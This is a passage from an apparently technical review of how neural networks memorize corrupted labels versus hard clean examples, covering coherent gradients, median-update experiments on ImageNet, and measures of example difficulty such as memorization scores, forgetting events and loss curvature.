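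A network can learn to recognize digits when 80% of its labels are wrong because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. Among images of a "3", 20% still have the label "3", while each of the other nine labels appears on only about 8.9%. The true class remains the most common label, so on average training still pushes the network towards it. Pristine examples don't need to be a majority, as long as they outnumber the examples with any single wrong label. Their lead over each wrong label shrinks at higher corruption rates, which fits the lower figures in the last row.

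The networks often went from predicting a corrupted example's true class to predicting some third class before they learned its wrong label. At a corruption rate of 80%, they predicted a third class for 36% of corrupted examples around epoch 16 and for 3% by epoch 200.

The gap between the phases makes early stopping useful. Training to the end lowered test accuracy by 12 to 66 percentage points compared with the best epoch. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule called Label Wave, which tracks how many training predictions change from one epoch to the next. The number falls while the network learns the shared patterns and rises as memorization begins. Stopping at the first minimum kept test accuracy within about one point of the best epoch at all four rates, without using any correct labels to decide when to stop.

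The timing was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and with other training settings. But all the runs used the same small network design and artificial noise, so the epoch numbers may not apply to other networks.

### Measuring memorization as information

The table counts an example as memorized when the network predicts the wrong label it was given. Baygorrea and Gomes compared this count with a measure from information theory: how much the network's prediction reveals about an image's training label when the true digit is already known. For example, some training images of a "3" have other labels. Before memorization, the network predicts "3" for nearly every image of a "3", whatever its label, so the prediction reveals almost nothing about the label. After memorization, the prediction reveals the label.

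Write *Y* for the true class, *Ỹ* for the training label and *Ŷ* for the prediction. The measure is

*I*(*Ŷ*; *Ỹ* | *Y*) / *H*(*Ỹ* | *Y*).

The denominator is the observer's uncertainty about the label when they know only the true class. The numerator is how much the prediction reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the random changes and 1 if they reveal every label.

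The numerator is one item in Baygorrea and Gomes's "information budget", which divides the information that predictions carry about individual images into three parts: information about the true class, information about the training label beyond the true class, and any remaining differences between images that share both. The first part dominated early in training, and the second grew later. For a network that has memorized everything, the first two parts make up about 59% and 41% of the total at a corruption rate of 20%, and 2% and 98% at a rate of 80%.

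The information measure differs from the count in three ways. First, it has no chance level to subtract. One type of corruption changes each selected label to the next digit, so that "3" becomes "4". With 40% of the labels changed, networks matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch. But they would have matched 19% by chance, because they gave the next digit to many images whether or not their labels were corrupted. The information measure was only 0.003.

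Second, the information measure detects when predictions depend on the training labels without matching them. A network that predicted a different wrong class for each wrong label, according to a fixed code, would score 0 on the count and 1 on the information measure. Third, the two scales are not interchangeable. At a corruption rate of 80%, the networks had memorized half of the corrupted examples by epoch 23, but the information measure, calculated from the predicted classes, did not reach one half until epoch 34.

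To check that the measure responds to training, Baygorrea and Gomes gave the test images random labels that the networks had never seen. At the end of training, the measure was at most 0.03 on these images, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 on the training set. But it added little to the count, because it rose almost exactly as the count did and most of its value followed from the networks' accuracies on pristine and corrupted examples. Correcting the count for chance gives nearly the same results, and both measures require the true labels.

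### What the order implies about difficulty

A network takes longer to fit a label that contradicts a widely shared pattern than one that agrees with it. But examples can also be learned late for other reasons. An example may be atypical, so few others support its label, or ambiguous, because similar images have different labels.

Group averages can also hide overlap in when networks learn pristine and corrupted examples. At a corruption rate of 20%, the MNIST networks matched 79.0% of all training labels at epoch 5. They had memorized at most 3% of the corrupted examples, or 360, so they must have got between about 600 and 960 of the 48,000 pristine ones wrong. They may therefore have memorized a few corrupted examples before learning the hardest pristine ones.

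On MNIST this overlap matters little. At every corruption rate from 20% to 80%, a randomly chosen corrupted example had a higher average loss over the first ten epochs than a randomly chosen pristine one in at least 97.7% of cases. But MNIST has few hard images, and on a more difficult dataset many correctly labelled examples could also have a high early loss. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) addresses this problem by tracking how the network's confidence in each class changes, instead of relying on the loss alone. In its tests on a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, confidence early in training usually rose faster for the true class than for any other, even on mislabelled images.

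Corruption also changes how the network fits the pristine examples. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked a statistic that is highest when predictions are moderately confident. For pristine examples, it peaked around epoch 4 at a corruption rate of 20%, but around epoch 28 at 80%, well into the memorization phase. They conclude that one cannot simply equate pristine examples with learning and corrupted examples with memorization.

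The final accuracies support this conclusion. At a corruption rate of 80%, the networks had fitted an estimated 97% of the pristine examples by epoch 200 but classified only 20% of unseen images correctly. The average memorization score of a pristine example was therefore about 0.77, by the same estimate that gave 0.14 at a corruption rate of 20%. The networks had recognized most digits correctly at epoch 3, but by the end they depended on having seen even the correctly labelled images in training. An example that is easy in a clean dataset can therefore require memorization in a heavily corrupted one.

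## Why might a corrupted example stand in for the hardest clean one?

A network learns an example quickly when training on other examples also improves its answer on that one. A plain "7" gains from every other plain "7" in the training set. A "7" with a bar through its stem gains less, because fewer images share its shape. A plain "7" randomly labeled "2" gains nothing, because no other image pairs that shape with that label except by accident. If difficulty is a lack of this gain, all three images lie on one scale, with the corrupted one at the hardest end.

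If corrupted examples could stand in for the hardest clean ones, they would be useful because a researcher can make any number of them and know exactly which they are. Hard clean examples are laborious to find and easy to confuse with labelling errors. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (Liu, Lin and Jaggi, 2021) concludes that examples with random labels are "simply extremely difficult examples". The main proposed explanation is the coherent gradients hypothesis, which Chatterjee introduced in 2020 and later developed with colleagues at Google.

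### How examples share updates

Each training step follows the average of many per-example gradients. A per-example gradient is the change to the parameters that training on one example alone would make, up to sign and step size. Chatterjee illustrates the effect of averaging with two examples, each of which the network can fit equally well through parameters that affect only that example or through parameters that affect both. The first example's gradient is then **a** + **c** and the second's is **b** + **c**, where **a**, **b** and **c** are at right angles to one another. In their sum, **a** + **b** + 2**c**, the shared direction is twice as strong as either private one, so the parameters move further along it.

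With thousands of similar examples, the shared direction would be thousands of times as strong. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds general patterns this way, moving first along strong directions shared by many examples and making slow progress along weak ones that come from only one or a few. If a dataset has no common patterns, as with fully random labels, every direction is weak and the network has to fit each example separately.

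Strong directions should also generalize. Removing one example barely changes a direction that thousands of other examples support, but it can eliminate a weak one. A parameter change that does not depend on any particular training example should work equally well for an image outside the training set.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, define a measure of coherence. For *m* examples with gradients **g**₁, …, **g**ₘ,

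α = ‖mean of the **g***ᵢ*‖² / mean of the ‖**g***ᵢ*‖².

The numerator is proportional to how much the average loss falls when all the examples share one small step, and the denominator to how much it would fall if each example could take its own step. The coherence α is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 1/*m* when they are all at right angles to each other. The product *m*α is easier to interpret because it is the number of examples that benefit from an average example's gradient, counting that example itself. It equals 1 when each example's gradient benefits only that example.

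### A worked example

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the hypothesis with a small linear regression in which one common feature predicts every label. The adapted version here adds an atypical example and a corrupted one. The model multiplies each of seven input features by a weight and adds up the results. Each of the six training examples has a private feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all the others. Most of the examples share the seventh feature.

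| Training example | Private feature | Common feature | Correct label | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four typical examples | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| One atypical example | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| One corrupted example | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

All the correct labels are +1 only to simplify the arithmetic. Flipping the signs of both an example's features and its label would not change its gradient.

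The loss for one example is half the squared difference between its label and the model's output. All weights start at zero, so all outputs do too. A gradient step of size *s* on the average loss moves each private weight by *s*/6 towards that example's training label. The four typical examples each raise the common weight by *s*/6 and the corrupted one lowers it by *s*/6, so it rises by (4 − 1)*s*/6 = *s*/2.

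The output for a typical example therefore moves towards its label by *s*/6 + *s*/2 = 2*s*/3. The atypical example lacks the common feature, so its output moves towards its label by only *s*/6. The corrupted example's private weight moves its output down by *s*/6, towards its label of −1, but the common weight moves it up by *s*/2, so the output moves *s*/3 away from the label overall.

The next table splits each movement into the part from the example's own gradient and the part from the other five. The last two columns show the calculation at later stages of training.

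| Example | Movement from its own gradient | Movement from the others | Total | Steps to halve the error (*s* = 0.1) | Size of private weight in the final fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | *s*/3 | *s*/3 | 2*s*/3 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Atypical | *s*/6 | 0 | *s*/6 | 42 | 1 |
| Corrupted | *s*/3 | −2*s*/3 | −*s*/3 | 70 | 1.5 |

Gradient descent from zero weights ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this fit the common weight is 0.5, and the private weights make up the rest of each label. Their sizes, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, indicate how much the model stores about each example, though the even spacing is a coincidence of the numbers used here. By both private weight size and learning time, the three kinds of example lie on one scale, with the corrupted one at the far end.

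But the atypical and corrupted examples are hard for different reasons. Only the atypical example's own gradient changes its output, whereas the other examples' gradients push the corrupted example's output away from its training label. With steps of size 0.1, the atypical output climbs steadily from 0 towards 1. The corrupted output first rises to about 0.14, on the side of its correct label, and turns negative only at step 26. If we leave the atypical example out of training, the model gives it an output of 0, which favors neither label. If we leave out the corrupted example, the model gives it 0.8, which is close to its correct label.

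Opposition can also occur when the label is correct, if an image has the features of another class, such as a "4" that looks like a "9". The same arithmetic then applies to it as to the corrupted example. Hard clean examples could therefore belong in either row of the table, depending on whether they are rare or resemble another class.

Deep networks may exaggerate these differences. Chatterjee and Zielinski added a layer to their regression by replacing each weight with a product of two weights, both starting near zero. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the other factor, so a weight grows faster as it gets larger. The lead of the common feature then increases exponentially. For the four training examples, *m*α stayed at 2.5 in the one-layer version but rose almost to 4, the maximum, in the two-layer version.

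*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* provides some evidence for the distinction between unaided and opposed examples in real networks. In its tests on human labelling errors, early training updates aligned most closely with the change that would raise the network's confidence in the true class, even on mislabelled images. The updates favoured the wrong labels only later in training.

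The same study compared images with similarly high loss early in training. On correctly labelled but hard pictures of dogs, confidence in "dog" rose slowly, but still faster than confidence in any other class. On pictures of cats labelled "dog", confidence in "cat" rose slightly faster than confidence in "dog". Loss alone would not separate the two groups, even though training favoured the given label in the first and the true class in the second. The wrong labels were human errors rather than random corruption, and the confidence curves are averages that may hide exceptions.

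### Coherence in real networks

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured coherence (*m*α) in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on samples of 50,000 ImageNet examples. With real images and labels, *m*α peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 during most of the learning. When they replaced the images with random noise, *m*α usually stayed below 5. In a third run, with half the labels randomized, pristine examples had higher coherence than corrupted ones, and the network learned them much faster.

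High coherence within a group means that its members benefit from one another's gradients. These measurements do not compare gradients across groups, so they cannot be used to tell whether other groups' gradients work against an example or merely fail to help it.

Chatterjee had earlier measured how much pristine and corrupted examples each contributed, as a group, to the fall in loss at each training step, using MNIST and a network with one hidden layer. At corruption rates of 25% and 50%, the pristine group contributed more at first. The corrupted group later overtook it, because the network had by then fitted the pristine examples and their gradients had shrunk. At 75%, the corrupted group contributed more from the start because it was so much larger. The average contribution per example over the first ten steps was higher for pristine examples, but Chatterjee found the difference only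 moderately convincing statistically. The estimates came from just 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights.

Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, tested the hypothesis by training three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Inception V3 and VGG-13) on ImageNet at corruption rates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The hypothesis predicts that learning slows as corruption increases, that networks learn pristine examples before corrupted ones, and that pristine examples take longer to learn when there are fewer of them. All three predictions held for every network.

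The networks also learned the corrupted examples more slowly at higher corruption rates, as did those in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs. The toy regression would suggest the reverse, since fewer pristine examples should mean less opposition. Zielinski and colleagues suspected that pristine examples teach the network features that later make it easier to memorize corrupted ones. To test this, they took a ResNet-18 that had fitted the true ImageNet labels and retrained it on fully random ones. This network reached 90% training accuracy in 62 epochs, compared with 81 for one that started from random parameters.

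A corrupted example therefore does get some help from the rest of the data. Other examples push the network away from the example's wrong label, but they also help build the internal features the network uses to tell images apart. The toy regression misses this second effect because its features are fixed.

### What happens without the weak directions?

Gradient measurements can only show a correlation with memorization. A stronger test is to weaken the directions that few examples support and see which examples the network then fails to learn.

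Chatterjee first did this by clipping. For each parameter separately, the training procedure pulled the most extreme per-example gradients in a batch of 100 back to less extreme values before adding them up. When it clipped at least the two highest and two lowest values, training accuracy on corrupted MNIST never exceeded the share of labels that were correct, so the network had largely lost the ability to memorize. Heavier clipping also lowered accuracy on the correct labels, and training sometimes became unstable.

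Clipping needs every per-example gradient, which makes it impractical for large networks. Zielinski and colleagues instead divided each batch into three groups, averaged the gradients within each group, and updated each parameter with the median of the three averages. If only one example in the batch would change a parameter, two of the three averages are zero, so the median is zero too. If many examples would make the same change, it appears in all three averages and the median keeps it. A faster variant takes the median over the current batch and the two before it, and adds less than 1% to the running time.

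They applied the faster variant to ImageNet with half the labels randomized. Ordinary training fitted both pristine and corrupted examples, but the median updates achieved high accuracy on the pristine ones and failed to learn the corrupted ones. Replacing the median of the three batches with their mean restored the ordinary behaviour, so the effect came from the median and not from reusing older batches. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes this work as the first large-scale confirmation of the hypothesis.

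Zielinski and colleagues then applied the same updates to ImageNet without added corruption, which tests directly whether hard clean examples behave like corrupted ones. They had scored each training image's difficulty by training eight networks to 50% accuracy and counting how many misclassified it. Ordinary training eventually fitted all the images.

| Networks that got the image wrong | Number of images | Fitted by median updates |
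|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 328,400 | 99.15% |
| 2 of 8 | 72,814 | 96.73% |
| 4 of 8 | 60,389 | 94.46% |
| 6 of 8 | 71,495 | 90.56% |
| 7 of 8 | 99,056 | 86.61% |
| 8 of 8 | 422,014 | 61.01% |

Median updates left about 16% of all training images unfitted, and roughly four-fifths of those came from the hardest group. Median updates therefore hinder the fitting of hard clean examples as well as corrupted ones, as the single scale predicts, but they hinder the clean ones much less. Most of the hardest images must still share something with other images, or the median would have removed their gradients too.

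Chatterjee and Zielinski found a wider gap with ResNet-50 and groups of 256 images. On unmodified ImageNet, the network reached almost 100% training accuracy with median updates, so it fitted nearly all the hard examples. When they replaced half of the images with random noise, the network trained the same way learned the real images well but not the noise. This comparison used noise images instead of corrupted labels, but it suggests that the right group size can separate hard clean examples from arbitrary ones, which would be impossible if they were equally isolated.

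Two other features of the experiment make the 61% figure hard to interpret. The hardest group probably contains some of ImageNet's own labelling errors, which would behave like corrupted examples because their labels are also wrong. Also, any procedure that slows learning will hurt performance most on the examples that a network learns last, regardless of why it learns them late. The control with averages does not rule this out, because it did not slow learning.

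*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tracked per-example gradients in a network's last layer during training with corrupted labels. While the network was memorizing, the corrupted examples spread the gradients into directions that had been weak or unused. The number of active directions rose, then collapsed once the network had fitted the labels. We would expect this if each corrupted example needs its own direction, but the result does not show whether hard clean examples produce a smaller version of the same effect.

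### Does difficulty depend on the rest of the dataset?

The argument for a single scale assumes that an example is hard because of how it relates to other examples. If some images were hard in themselves, for instance because they contained intricate shapes, a simple image with a corrupted label would be a poor stand-in for them.

To test whether hardness is intrinsic to an example, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on one ImageNet image at a time. They chose 500 images that all eight scoring networks had learned early and 500 that none had, and counted the steps until the loss fell below 0.05. The easy images took 43.12 steps on average and the hard ones 40.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that an example's hardness arises only from its interaction with the rest of the training set.

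The result rules out one simple alternative, that easy images are easy because they produce larger gradients. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that hard images are intrinsically more complex, because a network with only one training image doesn't have to distinguish it from anything else. The network can fit the label by raising its output for that class on every input, without using the details of the image. An intricate pattern would cause difficulty only when other training images make this simpler solution fail.

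They also built two datasets from the difficulty scores. Easy ImageNet consists of images that at most three of the eight networks got wrong, and Hard ImageNet of images that at least five got wrong. Each has 500,000 training and 50,000 test images. A ResNet-50 trained on Easy ImageNet had higher coherence and a smaller generalization gap than one trained on Hard ImageNet. It classified 71% of the easy test images correctly, while the network trained on Hard ImageNet classified only 17% of them correctly.

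Chatterjee and Zielinski use this result against the view that gradient descent simply tries out functions of increasing complexity. On that view, easy examples are far from the boundary between classes and hard examples are close to it. A network that had learned the hard examples would have located the boundary, so it should classify the easy ones correctly. The low accuracy suggests that hard examples, like corrupted ones, are scattered and do not jointly define the classes.

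The resemblance is limited, however. After training on random labels, Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network did no better than the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing. Training on the hard images gave 17% accuracy, so those images contained far more information about what their classes ordinarily look like than random labels could.

The figure also depends on the experiment. In the earlier study by Zielinski and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on hard images scored 44% on easy ones, compared with 85% for one trained on easy images. That study used one training run instead of eight to separate easy images from hard ones, so its hard set probably included more images of medium difficulty. In both experiments, networks trained on easy images did better on other easy images than networks trained on hard ones did, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

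### Objections to the gradient account

Coherence is sometimes high when a network is only memorizing. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that *m*α reached about 40 when AlexNet trained on images of random noise, as high as the peak for ResNet-50 on real photographs. AlexNet's peak on real images was more than twice as high and came much earlier, but on the simplest reading of the hypothesis, random data should have almost no coherence.

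They looked for the cause in individual layers. On random data, *m*α was close to 1 in the first layer, so each image pushed the parameters in its own direction, but in the final layers *m*α was about as high as on real data. They suggest that the first layer memorizes and the later layers then treat its outputs much alike, so an average over the whole network hides the difference. A two-layer version of their toy regression behaves this way, with *m*α at 1 in the first layer and 4 in the second.

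This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If coherence can be high while memorization happens elsewhere in the network, we can learn little from a high value unless we already know which layer is memorizing. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the whole-network measure a "blunt instrument" and list finding a better one as an open problem.

The mathematical link between coherence and generalization is also loose. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove an upper bound on the generalization gap in which the coherence at each step, α, enters through the factor √(2(1 − α)). For ResNet-50 on real images, an *m*α of 20 in a sample of 50,000 means that α is 0.0004. On random data, an *m*α of 2 means that α is 0.00004. The factor is about 1.414 in both cases, so the bound barely distinguishes the data on which the network generalizes from the data on which it doesn't. They say the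 bound is useful only qualitatively. The case for coherent gradients therefore rests mainly on the experiments with clipping and medians.

Liu and colleagues accept that similar gradients make examples easy, but they dispute that networks learn easy examples first. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST after giving 20,000 images random labels. As Chatterjee would predict, the gradients of correctly labelled images were much more alike than those of randomly labelled ones. But accuracy on the randomly labelled images also improved slightly in the first few epochs. They then measured how much of each example's gradient pointed in the direction of the batch update. By this measure, randomly labelled images contributed more on average than correctly labelled ones throughout training. They conclude that networks learn easy and hard examples at the same time but at different speeds,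 and that the hard ones drive the updates.

For most of training, this is compatible with coherent gradients. Late in the toy regression, the common weight has almost stopped moving, and the remaining errors on typical, atypical and corrupted examples are in the ratio 0.4 : 1 : 1.6. By Liu and colleagues' measure, their contributions are then 0.16 : 1 : 2.56, so the corrupted example contributes 16 times as much as a typical one. Its contribution comes through its private weight, which benefits no other example.

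The two accounts differ about the start of training. At the first step of the regression, the corrupted example's contribution is negative because its gradient points against the shared update. The accounts may disagree because a curve drawn by epoch could miss this early phase. Chatterjee found that the pristine examples' advantage was clearest over the first ten steps, and an epoch in Liu and colleagues' experiment had more than 200.

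Large gradients alone do not give a group of examples a large joint effect. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) tested this with groups of outliers. Outliers that lay far from the other data in a shared direction had a disproportionate influence on training. Randomizing their directions while keeping the distances the same removed this influence. Corrupted examples may each contribute a lot to an update without moving the network in a common direction.

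Liu and colleagues also compared training on easy and hard images, using CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network called VGG-11. Training on hard images substantially improved accuracy on easy ones, but training on easy images hardly improved accuracy on hard ones. They conclude that hard examples are more informative. The apparent conflict with the 17% result on ImageNet arises because the two studies make different comparisons. Chatterjee and Zielinski compared two training sets on the same easy test images, whereas Liu and colleagues compared transfer from hard to easy images with transfer from easy to hard. Zielinski and colleagues measured both directions on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and found the same asymmetry: 44% from hard to easy, but only 17% from easy to hard.

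Hard clean images carry some information about easy ones, but randomly labelled images carry almost none about which label belongs to which class. The network may therefore fit a corrupted example as slowly as a hard clean one but gain less from it.

Carbonnelle (2022) argues in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* that the intuition behind coherent gradients holds only at the very beginning of training, while the network still gets most examples wrong. Carbonnelle used artificial data with two classes of 15 clusters each and added noise to every example, which left some correctly labelled examples more similar to the opposite class than to their own. These difficult examples were few, but by about the sixth step they accounted for as much of the total loss as all the easy ones together. From then on they strongly influenced the direction of the updates.

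Chatterjee's own measurements include the same reversal, with corrupted examples taking over once the network has fitted the pristine ones. The objection therefore limits how long strong directions dominate, but it doesn't change the order in which the network learns. It also gives the single scale some unexpected support. Carbonnelle's difficult examples had correct labels, but their loss rose during the first steps, which means that the other examples were pushing the network away from those labels. Some hard clean examples are thus opposed in the same way as corrupted ones, at least in artificial data.

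Liu and Lu report a result that is harder to reconcile with this argument: in arithmetic tasks, their networks sometimes fitted wrong labels before correct ones. They explain that when each step uses the whole training set, the wrongly labelled examples contribute to every update in the same way, so training repeatedly moves in a direction that suits them. Because they are few, the same update can lower the loss by more per example for them than for the correctly labelled majority. The effect was strongest at low corruption rates, and it weakened or disappeared with small batches, where each step contains different wrong labels and progress on one batch rarely carries over to the next. When few labels are wrong and each step uses the whole training set, a corrupted example can therefore briefly be easier to fit than a correctly labelled one, whereas the argument places it among the hardest.

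## Do measures of difficulty rank corrupted and hard clean examples together?

Most proposed measures of a training example's difficulty rank corrupted examples at the difficult end, along with some hard clean ones. How much the two groups mix varies greatly between measures and datasets, and two examples can have the same score for different reasons.

### Why a random label scores near the maximum

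A corrupted example has a Feldman memorization score close to the maximum of 1, because networks fit its label when they train on it but almost never predict it otherwise. A network that has not trained on the image usually recognizes what it shows, so it predicts the corrupted label even less often than random guessing would.

The correct labels on other images therefore help raise the score. If every label in a ten-class dataset were random, a network could only guess the label of a left-out image. It would be right about 10% of the time, so the average score could not exceed about 0.9.

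A hard clean example can score as high as a corrupted one. If half of the networks trained without a badly written "4" read it as a "9", its score is about 0.5, and if nearly all of them do, its score is close to 1.

### Estimating the score on ordinary datasets

To estimate the score, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, and 4,000 each on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-100. Each subset contains 70% of the images, so about 1,400 of the ImageNet networks were trained with a given image and about 600 without it. Their error formula gives a typical error of at most about 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.035 for the other two datasets. Larger subsets would come closer to Feldman's original definition, but fewer networks would be trained without a given image.

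*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) checked the subset estimates by leaving out 150 random CIFAR-100 images one at a time and retraining one network for each. The estimates closely tracked the resulting scores, although the individual scores were rough because each relied on only one retrained network.

Feldman and Zhang also retrained without the roughly 32% of ImageNet images that scored at least 0.3, a group that includes atypical images, outliers and labelling errors. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of images at random. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy, so the network loses little without them. The larger drop indicates that, on balance, the network was learning something useful from the high-scoring images. If most of them had resembled corrupted examples,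 removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random images did, or even raised it.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the influence of each training image on each test image, meaning how much its presence in the training set raised the chance of a correct answer. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a training image with a memorization score of at least 0.25 had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, for which accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. For 774 of those test images, only one training image met the influence threshold.

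Memorizing a rare photograph can therefore help when a similar one appears later, whereas memorizing a random label can help only by accident. Some of the benefit in CIFAR-100 is an artefact, because the pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-copies or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those looked alike without coming from the same series.

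### Cheaper measures

Few researchers can train thousands of networks to score one dataset. Most of the alternatives follow a single training run.

**Forgetting events.** In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues counted forgetting events, in which a network classifies an example correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. On clean CIFAR-10, about 31% of the images were never forgotten once learned, in any of five runs. On MNIST the share was 92%. When they randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most-forgotten images were corrupted ones, and no corrupted image was learned and then never forgotten. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels.

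In another test, 20% of the images kept their labels but had heavy random noise added to their pixels. Their counts resembled those of images with corrupted labels, so the counts can't distinguish a label that conflicts with the other images from one that they merely fail to support.

An example's **consistency score** is how often networks classify it correctly when it is left out of training, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* by training 2,000 networks at each size, from 10% to 90% of the data. At any one size, this frequency is the second of the two probabilities in Feldman's memorization score. If networks always fit the example when they train on it, its memorization score is one minus this frequency.

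Varying the size of the training subset gives information that a single memorization score does not. Networks classified typical images correctly even after training on a small subset. The lowest-ranked images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remained difficult even with 90% of the training data, and accuracy on them was sometimes below chance. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who learn the regular past tense and start saying "goed". More data strengthens the general pattern, which gives the wrong answer for exceptions. For some hard clean examples in real datasets, as for corrupted ones, the rest of the training data thus favors a different label.

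The full consistency score takes as much computation to calculate as Feldman and Zhang's, so the same study tested substitutes. The best was the network's confidence in an example's training label, averaged over the epochs so far. Its rank correlation with the consistency score reached about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. Measures of similarity between raw pixels reached at most 0.15.

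They then gave 25% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels and selected the quarter of the dataset with the lowest average confidence. Over 95% of the selected images were corrupted. Fewer than 625 of the 12,500 selected images were therefore clean, which is less than 2% of all clean images. At this corruption rate, corrupted examples mostly had lower average confidence than hard clean ones, with a small overlap.

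Baldock and colleagues measure difficulty by prediction depth, which Usynin and colleagues describe as the earliest layer whose output is enough to predict an example's label correctly. Easier examples need only early layers, and examples that need later ones are more likely to be memorized. We expect a corrupted example to have a high depth, because the network can't predict "6" for a mislabelled "1" until some layer separates it from the other "1"s. An intricate but correctly labelled photograph could also have a high depth.

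**Loss curvature.** *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) measures how sharply the loss bends when an image changes slightly. The method calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how each pixel affects the loss. It moves every pixel up or down at random by a small fixed amount, recalculates the gradient and squares the size of the change. The score is the average of this value over all training epochs. The loss should be fairly flat around a typical image, which has many neighbours with the same label. It should bend sharply around a corrupted image, because fitting the wrong label requires the network to make an exception for one image in the middle of another class. When 1% of MNIST labels were corrupted, the corrupted images had some of the highest curvatures.

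On clean datasets, curvature detected pairs of duplicate images with different labels, which the memorization score missed. Of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature, 45 belonged to such pairs. CIFAR-100 has similar pairs, including one picture labelled both "girl" and "baby". A network can't predict both labels for the same image, so the memorization scores of two exact copies can average at most 0.5. An example can therefore be among the hardest in the dataset and still have only a middling memorization score.

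*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up an example's loss over all of training. An example that the network learns late has a high loss for longer, so its total is larger. The total is also less sensitive to chance than the epoch at which the network first classifies the example correctly, because the network may learn an example, forget it and learn it again.

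*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with the gradient with respect to the image. On average this gradient rises early in training, peaks and then declines. Stopping near the peak makes the measure about 140 times faster to compute than curvature. An online summary of the paper gives correlations with the memorization score of 0.72 on CIFAR-100 and 0.52 on ImageNet.

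### How much mixing do the detection rates allow?

Studies of these measures usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example gets a higher difficulty score than a randomly chosen pristine one. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. The next table compares three measures at two corruption rates. Learning time is the epoch at which the network learns an example.

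| Measure | Results from | CIFAR-10, 1% corrupted | CIFAR-10, 10% corrupted | CIFAR-100, 1% corrupted | CIFAR-100, 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | Ravikumar and colleagues | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Curvature | Ravikumar and colleagues | 97.2% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Curvature | Garg and colleagues | 97.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 84.3% |
| Learning time | Ravikumar and colleagues | 49.5% | 49.5% | 52.6% | 52.0% |
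| Learning time | Garg and colleagues | 87.3% | 83.0% | 85.2% | 78.5% |

Even with the best figures, many pristine examples can rank above corrupted ones, because the figures are averages over all pristine examples, most of which are easy. At a corruption rate of 1%, CIFAR-100 has 500 corrupted images and 49,500 pristine ones. An AUROC of 98.9% means that, on average, 1.1% of the pristine images score higher than a given corrupted one. That is about 540 images, more than the total number of corrupted ones. This average could come mostly from a few badly ranked corrupted images, or from a thorough mixture of both kinds at the top of the list. With the lower figure for curvature, 90.9%, the average rises to about 4,500 images.

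The table also shows how much the results depend on experimental details. For curvature on CIFAR-100 at 10% corruption, the two studies report 84.3% and 98.9%, although two researchers worked on both. Learning time detects corrupted examples fairly well in one study and no better than chance in the other. The definition of learning time may be part of the reason. Ravikumar and colleagues used the first epoch at which the network got the example right, so one lucky guess early in training would make a corrupted example look easy. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* used the point after which the network kept getting the example right, and found that this closely tracked Feldman and Zhang's estimates.

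### How far do the measures agree with one another?

The most direct comparison also comes from Ravikumar and colleagues. They correlated Feldman and Zhang's published scores with several measures that take little compute, using datasets with no added corruption. The correlations below are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The loss sensitivity measure comes from Arpit and colleagues' 2017 study.

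| Measure | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorized | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting events | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

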